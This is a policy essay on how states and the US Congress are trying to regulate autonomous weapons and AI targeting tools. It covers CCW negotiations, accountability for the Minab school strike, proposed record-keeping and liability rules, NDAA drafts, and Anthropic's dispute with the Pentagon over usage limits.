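Russia's delegate saw no convincing reason for any new restriction and said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war causes. Russia accepts that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to decide what form that control should take. Other governments would then have no common standard for judging a Russian strike.

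Israel's delegate objected that "human judgment and control", presented as one concept, could suggest continuous human control over a weapon. Israel still held that people exercise judgement when they design and deploy a weapon, so it wanted the text to require a lawful result and let armies choose how to achieve it. That makes sense for a ship's defensive gun, whose crew has no time to consider each missile. For an attack on land, however, the result is known only after the strike, when it is too late to protect anyone, which is partly why rules about procedure exist.

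In their Lieber Institute article, Mako and Al-Thani doubt that a flexible standard would survive a long, intense war. They cite the 20-second approvals in Gaza that Israeli officers described as a sign that "appropriate" judgement can become a formality, though they acknowledge that American rules differ from Israel's. The Gaza approvals also concerned a decision-support system, so a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have prevented them.

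### China's acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China has supported a ban in principle while defining the banned weapons very narrowly. In a 2022 working paper for the CCW, it divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable ones five features:

1. They are lethal.
2. They operate without human intervention from start to finish.
3. Nobody can stop them once they have started.
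4. They kill indiscriminately.
5. They learn by themselves and can develop beyond what people expect.

Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as they remain under human control, comply with the law of war and can be suspended by people at any time.

If a weapon must have all five features to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch would not fall into that category. Few armies would want a weapon they could not stop, so the ban would restrict China very little. The acceptable category is harder to meet, because few loitering munitions could be suspended at any time after losing their communications link. But the paper does not make clear how it would treat weapons that fall between the two categories. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* criticises this approach as opaque and says it leaves ample room for interpretation. At the preparatory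 meeting in September 2026, China supported continuing to develop rules by consensus within the CCW and did not call for a treaty.

### What the General Assembly has asked for

The UN General Assembly passes resolutions by majority vote, so no single state can block one, but the resolutions aren't binding. The table shows the votes in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and sends its draft resolutions to the full Assembly.

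| Year | States in favour | What the resolution asked for |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | A report by the Secretary-General on states' views |
| 2024 | 161 | Informal consultations in New York |
| 2025 | 156 | Completion of the experts' elements, with later negotiation in view |
| 2026 | 163 | Negotiation of an instrument |

Support hardly grew over these years, but the request became much stronger. The United States voted against the resolution for the first time in 2025. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025) highlighted that year's call on the CCW to finish its elements "with a view to future negotiation". The 2025 text, adopted by the UN General Assembly as resolution 80/57, also acknowledged that new technologies could sometimes help protect civilians, so a state could vote for it without believing that autonomous weapons always make war worse.

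A vote for a resolution is a weaker commitment than readiness to negotiate in the CCW. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement that they were ready to start negotiating from the experts' draft. A year later, 76 states supported negotiations, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Since 2024 the experts had worked on a draft they called the rolling text, which characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Delegates were still arguing about this sentence on the last day, 4 September. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, explained it before the group adopted the text, according to a United Nations transcript.

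He said that a system's capability matters, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. On this reading, a drone that can attack by itself would count even if its crew normally approved every shot. The Kargu-2's classification would therefore depend on whether it can strike autonomously, which its manufacturer denies, rather than on the disputed claim that it was used that way in Libya.

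The chair also addressed the ambiguity in the word "select". A weapon falls outside the characterisation if the people planning an attack have identified a particular formation and the weapon attacks only that formation. This would exclude a group of missiles fired at a column of tanks that an officer has found. A weapon falls within the characterisation if the planners have named only a class of targets and the system determines which objects in that class to attack, as a munition sent to find any radar in a district would.

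This gives governments a shared description of what they are discussing, which they lacked in 2019. But the chair called it a working characterisation, and Türkiye stated for the record that it does not limit what states may agree later.

### The argument over "control and human judgement"

The July draft of the report required "human judgement and control". During the final session the chair proposed "control and human judgement" instead. Israel, Britain and Singapore supported the change, while Norway, Pakistan and others disliked it.

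The order matters because it determines which words "human" describes. Pakistan's delegate said that the new phrase could suggest that a machine might control itself. Human Rights Watch (2026) wanted "human" attached to both words. Britain replied that human mechanisms are only some of the controls that keep a weapon within the law. For instance, a timer that disables a munition after an hour is a control even if nobody is watching. Both positions are reasonable, and a sentence saying that people must set such controls and remain able to enforce them could have satisfied both sides.

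Delegates disagreed even more about when a person must judge whether an attack is lawful. The chair's proposal allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the attack would be lawful. Pakistan objected that a state could meet this requirement by making the determination in good faith before launch, even if it could not constrain the weapon afterwards. Ireland and Norway proposed that people must also remain able to act on their judgement while the system operates.

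Singapore thought this would contradict the idea of autonomy, because nobody could usefully intervene in an air defence system that had seconds to respond. Norway answered that it was not asking for constant control, only that someone be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one. The two positions are compatible for the ship's gun, whose crew can assess the area before switching it on, but they conflict for a munition that flies for hours out of communication.

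The ICRC took a middle position. Its delegate said that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. A weapon that briefly searches an empty stretch of sea could meet this requirement without a communications link.

Delegates also discussed a list of practical measures, including limits on targets, duration and area, and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Israel and Canada treated these measures as options that depend on the context. Bangladesh and the ICRC thought this would turn essential safeguards into suggestions. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC also wanted to restore a limit on the number of attacks a weapon could make before someone authorised more, which would have brought the text closer to Article 36's original demand for control over individual attacks.

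### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September, though the chair had stopped the clock that evening and the meeting ended in the early hours of the next day. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* describes the text as non-binding and reports that the United States sought flexibility on human judgement.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what Russia, the United States and others had removed or weakened. The chair gave a more favourable account when he presented the report to the preparatory meeting.

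| Subject | Before the final changes | Adopted report, according to Human Rights Watch | Adopted report, according to the chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable law | International law, in particular humanitarian law | Humanitarian law only | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required | References removed | People must be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects |
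| Ethical considerations | Mentioned | Reference removed | Not discussed |
| Design and development | Mentioned | References removed | Measures to reduce risk at various stages of a weapon's life |

The two accounts of the applicable law may differ less than they seem. Norway's delegate thought the phrase "applicable in armed conflict" would include human rights law to the extent that it applies in war. States that wanted to exclude human rights law could read the phrase differently.

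By January, negotiators had deleted the predictability requirement from the draft, and Human Rights Watch complained about the deletion in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). By August they had restored it, and ICRC (2026) argued that it helped put the ban on indiscriminate attacks into practice. The experts then removed it again. The chair's remaining requirement, that people can understand a weapon's expected effects, partly covers predictability, since nobody can anticipate the effects of a truly unpredictable weapon.

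Losing traceability may matter more for accountability. A commander may understand a munition's likely effects before launch, yet no one may be able to work out afterwards why it attacked a particular vehicle. Peru had welcomed the draft's statements that accountability cannot pass to machines and that these weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command. The chair confirmed that the adopted elements include measures on responsibility. But it is harder to hold people accountable if the weapon leaves no record of what it did.

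The elements also include prohibitions. The July draft would have banned the use of autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text restricts systems that cannot comply with that law, which mostly repeats what the law already forbids. Before the adoption, Türkiye said it read every "must" in the text as describing an existing obligation that applies only to states already bound by it. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, so on its reading the elements would not bind it to that protocol's rules on precautions.

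Austria's delegate said the outcome was well below his country's expectations because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. He still considered it a solid basis for negotiations. A state that opposed a treaty could also accept the text because it changed so little.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that members start negotiating a binding instrument to prohibit or restrict lethal autonomous weapons. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal. The CCW decides by consensus, so any one of the three could have blocked it.

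Russia also raised procedural objections. Diplomats told Reuters that these led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to the Greek site Infocom. The conference never formally reviewed the convention and its existing protocols. Negotiators argued over a few words through the last night and finished after four in the morning.

States agreed on a new mandate for the Group of Governmental Experts. According to A News, the group will work through 2027 and 2028 and continue developing an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons and how states should implement it, alongside other possible measures. In 2028 it will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol to the CCW.

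The group's previous mandate was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The experts now have to "elaborate" the instrument itself, which is some progress, but it could still be a political declaration or a guide to good practice. Its subject also favours those who think existing law is enough. Humanitarian law now permits targeting people, so a text about applying that law has no obvious place for a ban on doing so.

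Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument concluded by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, according to A News, again urged states to ban unpredictable weapons and weapons that directly target people. The campaigner Beatrice Fihn described the decision as "pushing the can down the road for two more years", according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

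Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Stop Killer Robots has suggested the General Assembly, where no single country has a veto. A treaty made there could be much stricter and include the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people. The United States, Russia and Israel would probably stay out, though they might join a weaker treaty, so supporters have to choose between stricter rules and a better chance of including those states.

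### Decision-support systems fall outside

A platform like Maven doesn't attack anything until people order a strike, so it doesn't fit the experts' characterisation, even on the chair's broad reading. If engineers connected the same software to armed drones so that it could launch attacks without approval, the combined system would fit it.

This boundary is defensible because a person using decision-support software still has the last chance to refuse, and the law already requires that person to verify the target. But the boundary could encourage armies to keep a nominal human in the process. An army could avoid a future treaty's rules on time, area and predictability by having an officer approve each of the software's proposals after a few seconds.

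A separate group of UN resolutions covers military AI more broadly. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted one proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. It affirmed that international law applies to military AI throughout its life cycle and asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views, focusing on matters other than lethal autonomous weapons. This put decision-support systems on the UN's agenda, but the resolution set no standard for how carefully anyone must check the output of those systems.

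The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in 2023, governments recognised that AI can shape people's decisions and pledged to keep humans responsible for them. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, not including China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action" that calls for appropriate human involvement in military AI.

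The United States used the Hague summit to launch its own political declaration, which covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. It recommends training the people who use or approve these systems, partly to reduce automation bias. This addresses the problem of the hurried reviewer more directly than anything in the CCW's elements. However, the declaration is voluntary, and like the REAIM documents, it sets no minimum time for checking a target and does not require the reviewer to see the underlying evidence.

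Support for the summits has since weakened. At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the final document. The United States and China did not sign it.

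## What would show who decided, and who could be made to answer?

The proposed treaty elements leave out decision-support systems, so for now only national rules could require an army to preserve evidence of how it chose a target like the school in Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal investigation attributed that strike to an accumulation of small decisions. When fault is spread so widely, each person can blame someone else or the software. Lawmakers and lawyers have proposed records and investigations to establish who did what, and new forms of liability to make someone bear the consequences.

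### The record of one strike

U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would require systems to keep "relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions" for review after an attack. The bill covers AI capabilities as well as autonomous weapons, so this requirement would probably apply to Maven. But it would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", which would let the Pentagon keep much less.

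US forces already keep target folders, but their assessments of civilian harm after strikes have not covered the technology used to choose the target, as Airwars found when it investigated al-Rawi's death. The table expands the bill's three items into the record that would be needed for one strike.

| Stage | What to record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Original entry | Who listed the site, when, on what evidence, and the date of the last image check | Whether the information was out of date |
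| Contrary information | Notes in other databases, who received them and what they did | Whether anyone had warned that the site had changed |
| Software | Version, input data and settings, and who chose the settings | Whether the program made an error or repeated one |
| Proposal | The label, rank and confidence rating on the reviewer's screen | What the reviewer had reason to doubt |
| Review | Which images and reports the reviewer opened, for how long, and what they changed | Whether the reviewer checked the target or only clicked |
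| Civilian harm | The estimate, any objection, and who overruled it | Who accepted the risk |
| Approval | The commander's name, and any orders about deadlines or numbers of targets | Whether pressure came from higher up |
| Attack and aftermath | Final checks before launch, and the first reports of civilian deaths | When commanders learned of the mistake |

A log of the files each reviewer opened would tell a careful analyst from one who just clicked through the queue.

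Investigators could also use the record to rerun the software. Suppose a program proposed striking a school that was listed in a database as a barracks. Investigators could correct that entry and rerun the program with everything else unchanged. If the school drops off the target list, the wrong entry explains why the program proposed it. If the school stays on the list, something else was wrong. A language model may give a different answer each time, so the army would also have to store the original output.

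The "decision logic" that the bill calls for may not exist in readable form. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls such systems a black box in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Even if nobody can explain how a system reached its output, an army can still record the inputs, the output and who chose the settings.

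The record would miss anything people did outside the system, such as a phone call urging a planner to hurry. It could also make the last reviewer a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for an outcome they had little control over. The record would show that this person spent 40 seconds reviewing a school as a target, but if it left out the order to prepare 1,000 targets, an investigator might never ask who had allowed so little time.

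### An expiry date for target files

Putting an expiry date on target files would turn the legal duty to verify targets into a specific task. Each file would lapse after a fixed period, and nobody could use it until an analyst had compared the site with recent images and searched other databases for notes that contradicted it.

The strike in Minab is an example of what such a rule could catch. The school stood next to a military base, and satellite images suggest that the walls separating the two were complete by 2017. Even if files lapsed only every five years, someone would have had to look at the site again before the strike in February 2026. The search for notes would matter too, because by 2019 an analyst had noticed that the site had changed, but logged this in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

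The nearest existing measure is a software function that Palantir added to Maven after the strike, which re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags anything that would disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. But the function cannot flag a note it cannot access, and no outsider has published a test of it. In July, Democratic senators asked the Pentagon for a plan of "specific corrective actions", according to Reuters (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). They left the details to the department.

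Rechecking would miss changes that don't show from above, such as families sheltering in an old barracks. It would also do little for targets that turn up during a battle and have no old file.

### Staff with the power to stop a strike

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) reports that after a US drone killed 10 civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Biden administration hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm. These staff mapped where civilians lived and suggested less dangerous ways to attack. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later closed most of their units, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one.

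The team's reviews had become routine but were never compulsory, and it did not review the Minab site. The officials who described the investigation weren't sure a review would have helped. With 1,000 targets to check in a 12-hour shift, the one remaining person would have had 43 seconds for each.

Giving civilian-protection staff the power to stop strikes would go further than the old system of reviews. A target would stay off the list until they cleared it or a named senior commander overruled them in writing. An overruled objection would still be useful later as proof that the commander knew of the danger.

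Kelly's bill would create a Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Office under the Secretary of Defense. The office would oversee how planners consider civilians and would coordinate investigations, but the bill gives it no power to block an attack. A future secretary could not abolish the office, because Congress would have created it. But the bill sets no minimum staff, so a secretary could leave the office with very few people. The staff would also need sources other than the planners' database, or they would probably clear the same wrong target.

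### Who should investigate?

Admiral Brad Cooper heads Central Command, which carried out the Minab strike, and he also ordered the investigation into it. Officials say the investigation has been almost complete for months. But in October, Hegseth's advisers told Pentagon staff that they intended to hold the report until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was still going on.

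An investigator from outside the command would have less reason to protect it, and a fixed publication date would prevent this kind of delay. The UN's independent fact-finding mission on Iran has published its conclusions. It found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". But the mission can't compel the Pentagon to hand over its logs, which are the best evidence of what each person knew.

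Kelly's bill would set up a central repository of incidents, modelled on the reporting systems that airlines and air traffic controllers use. It would include cases where a system selected a target against the commander's intent, even if the target was not attacked. Recording these cases would help measure how well human review works, because records of mistaken strikes alone don't show how many errors reviewers caught.

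Aviation safety reporting depends on people admitting mistakes without fear of punishment. An army could not promise this and then use the reports to convict the people who wrote them. Aviation authorities generally keep safety investigations separate from criminal ones, and an army could do the same, though it would have to run two inquiries. The bill would send the repository's findings to Congress in classified briefings twice a year, so the public and the victims' families might never see them.

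### Paying victims without proving a crime

Rebecca Crootof, a law professor at the University of Richmond, wants states to pay for what she calls "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong, for which the wrongdoer owes compensation instead of facing prison. In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, she proposed making states liable for serious violations of the law of war even if no individual had the guilty mind that a war crime requires. In 2022 she extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks.

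The two versions treat honest mistakes differently. If a missile hits a clinic despite every feasible check, the attack may be lawful, in which case the state would owe nothing under the 2016 version. Under the 2022 version, the victims' families would only have to show that the state's missile caused the deaths.

Crootof thinks the high bar for war crimes is appropriate but leaves a loophole for accidents, because a government can call each strike a tragic mistake and carry on as before. She argues that compensation would give victims some recognition and give armed forces another reason to take care.

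War torts would also remove most of the benefit of blaming software. The state would have to pay whether an analyst, a general or a program chose the clinic, so blaming the program would not help the state in court.

There is no international system of war torts, but governments sometimes pay without admitting legal responsibility. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the Iranians who died on Iran Air Flight 655, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot it down. Iran had taken the case to the International Court of Justice. Families at Minab face an earlier obstacle, because the US government has not publicly accepted that it carried out the strike.

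Compensation might not deter a rich state, which could treat it as a cost of war. The 2022 version could also make an attacker pay for deaths that the enemy helped cause by hiding weapons in a hospital. A tribunal could divide the cost between the two sides, but both would first have to accept its authority.

### Reaching commanders and suppliers

The International Criminal Court cannot convict a commander for carelessness alone, so lawmakers who want to punish a failure to verify would need an offence that doesn't require an intention to harm civilians. American military law already has one, negligent dereliction of duty, but the military itself decides whether to bring charges. Crootof prefers compensation, partly because she opposes criminal liability where nobody acted wilfully.

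A wider offence could make commanders more careful about approving long lists, but it could also punish a colonel for a timetable that the White House had set. To avoid this, the offence would have to cover those who imposed the timetable as well as the person who signed the list.

Users may assume that a supplier's software checks the data, while the supplier assumes that the users do. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated information, though it isn't clear why. Palantir, which supplies Maven, says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault in the Minab strike. People familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for data quality, but that users often come to rely on such tools in ways the contracts don't provide for.

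A contract could state which party must check the age of each database entry, and the supplier could show this on the screen. Congress could also let victims sue a company that concealed a known fault, despite the immunities that now protect contractors. Such lawsuits would help only where the product was defective, so a supplier whose map correctly displayed the contents of an outdated database would probably still owe nothing.

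### Secrecy, speed and burden

Armed forces have good reasons to keep targeting records secret. A complete record would reveal what their sensors can see and which informants they have, and an enemy who stole thousands of such records could learn how to hide. But secrecy during a war doesn't rule out a later public account. The British board of inquiry into the Tornado shootdown publicly explained the Patriot's faults while the weapon was still in use. For weapons waivers, the Pentagon must already send Congress an unclassified explanation and may add a classified annex, and the same format would suit a public account of targeting decisions.

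Hegseth has been the most prominent advocate of speed. In his January 2026 AI strategy memo, he told the department that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). When he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (The Straits Times, *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*).

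This objection is strong when a missile is approaching a ship but weak when the target is a building whose file is years old. The Trump administration set the timetable for the first day of the Iran war, so it could have allowed more time to recheck old files. At ten minutes each, rechecking 1,000 files would take about 167 hours of staff time, or a little over eight hours for 20 analysts. An automatic log wouldn't delay anyone. Kelly's bill also states that it doesn't prohibit autonomous systems that intercept incoming threats under human supervision.

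Bill Bender, a retired general and former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but warns against controls that constrain AI unnecessarily. He expects the hard part will be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that the rules expire after one or two years, which would partly address his concern.

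Keeping such records is also less novel than it sounds. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has told teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. There seems to be little reason to document bombing targets less thoroughly than software.

Better checking may save effort. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of those that harmed civilians in Afghanistan. As special operations missions harmed civilians less often, more of them succeeded. Better intelligence could explain both trends, but the result suggests that protecting civilians need not make an army less effective.

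### What American rules require now

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is still Directive 3000.09. The 2023 revision kept the two senior reviews of each weapon and the waiver for urgent military need.

Congress has gradually demanded more information about how the Pentagon uses the directive. Basumallik and colleagues list three duties that now apply:

- The Pentagon must brief Congress within 30 days of changing the directive.
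- It must report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.
- It must notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons, the system and the expected duration.

These duties would help Congress find out who let a weapon into service, but not who chose a particular target with it. A waiver could also outlast its expected duration without a new notice. The public learns even less, since the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

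President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. It ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by about 3 September, and annual reviews after that. It is not clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress could enact some of these measures through the National Defense Authorization Act, its annual defence policy bill. The House column in the table combines the House armed services committee's draft with a provision from the version the full House passed in July. The Senate column describes the Senate committee's draft.

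| Subject | House | Senate |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons, and AI that recommends or influences decisions about force, including target development | Autonomous weapons and military AI |
| Human responsibility | Procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force | Design that lets commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" |
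| Incidents | A programme to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities | A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Minab report | To the House committee within 30 days of completion | Language to compel release of this and other civilian-harm investigations |

The House draft explicitly covers decision-support software for planning, developing targets, matching weapons to them and recommending attacks, so it would close the gap that treaty negotiators have left. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change".

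The Senate draft is more detailed about what a system must be able to do. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), it would require human supervision, a way to intervene, and records of target-selection data and logic. It would also make the existing review of autonomous weapons a legal requirement. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the department has proposed cutting that office's budget by two thirds.

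NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft still doesn't specify what human judgment must involve. An officer who approved a target in 20 seconds could claim to have exercised judgment. A rule requiring the officer to open a minimum set of evidence would be easier to enforce.

The 30-day deadline in the House clause on Minab starts only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon decides when that is. Counting from the date of the strike would avoid this weakness. The clause also requires the report to go to a committee, not to the public.

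None of this was law by mid-October, and negotiators were still working on a final text. The Senate had failed in July to start debate on its version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Defense Daily's *House Narrowly Votes To Pass $1.15 Trillion FY ‘27 NDAA* reports that Democrats then won both chambers in the midterms. From January, their committee chairs can subpoena the Minab report whether or not the bill passes.

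### Can a supplier set limits?

In its contract dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School*. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon feared that soldiers could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation. Both concerns bear on accountability, because a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails, but a commander who must answer for an operation has reason to object if a company can restrict it.

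On 3 March Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws, which let the Pentagon exclude its products from defence contracts. Anthropic sued over both, and the courts disagreed:

- **California, 27 August:** A federal court ruled for Anthropic. The law in question concerns the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a system. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy.
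- **Washington, D.C., 25 September:** An appeals court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The second law covers risks from "any person", so the majority did not require hostile intent. It held that the exclusion resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and not from its public advocacy.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California injunction still blocks the broader of the two exclusions, but the Pentagon can keep enforcing the other. Anthropic has challenged the September ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (13 November 2026).

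The June memorandum makes such limits riskier for every supplier. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that it directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" contrary to its policy. A company also may not withdraw a deployed model from military use on its own, even for safety reasons, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

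Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons would not have prevented the Minab strike, because people approved the target. Crootof argues that private companies should not have to guard against misuse, because they usually have an incentive to overstate what their products can do. A supplier's warning can still matter after a strike, because a commander who put a model into an autonomous weapon after its maker had called it unreliable could hardly claim not to have known the risk.

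The Senate's draft defence bill would ban AI from applying lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The ban would be weaker than Anthropic's limit, because the Pentagon's directive uses the same words and still allows fully autonomous weapons.

### How Britain's rules differ

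Britain has a similar standard for weapons. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervision during the attack or limits that people set beforehand. Like the American phrase, it leaves much to the judgment of whoever decides what is appropriate.

British rules on military AI are broader than Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons. JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, covers AI across defence, including decision-support software, and requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for it. The American policy applies only to weapons, so the US military can field a targeting platform without the directive's senior review.

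Britain has also joined Additional Protocol I and the International Criminal Court. British forces are therefore bound by treaty to verify targets, and the court could try a British officer for a war crime if British authorities were unwilling or unable to do so. But the Ministry of Defence can rewrite its AI policies without a vote in Parliament.
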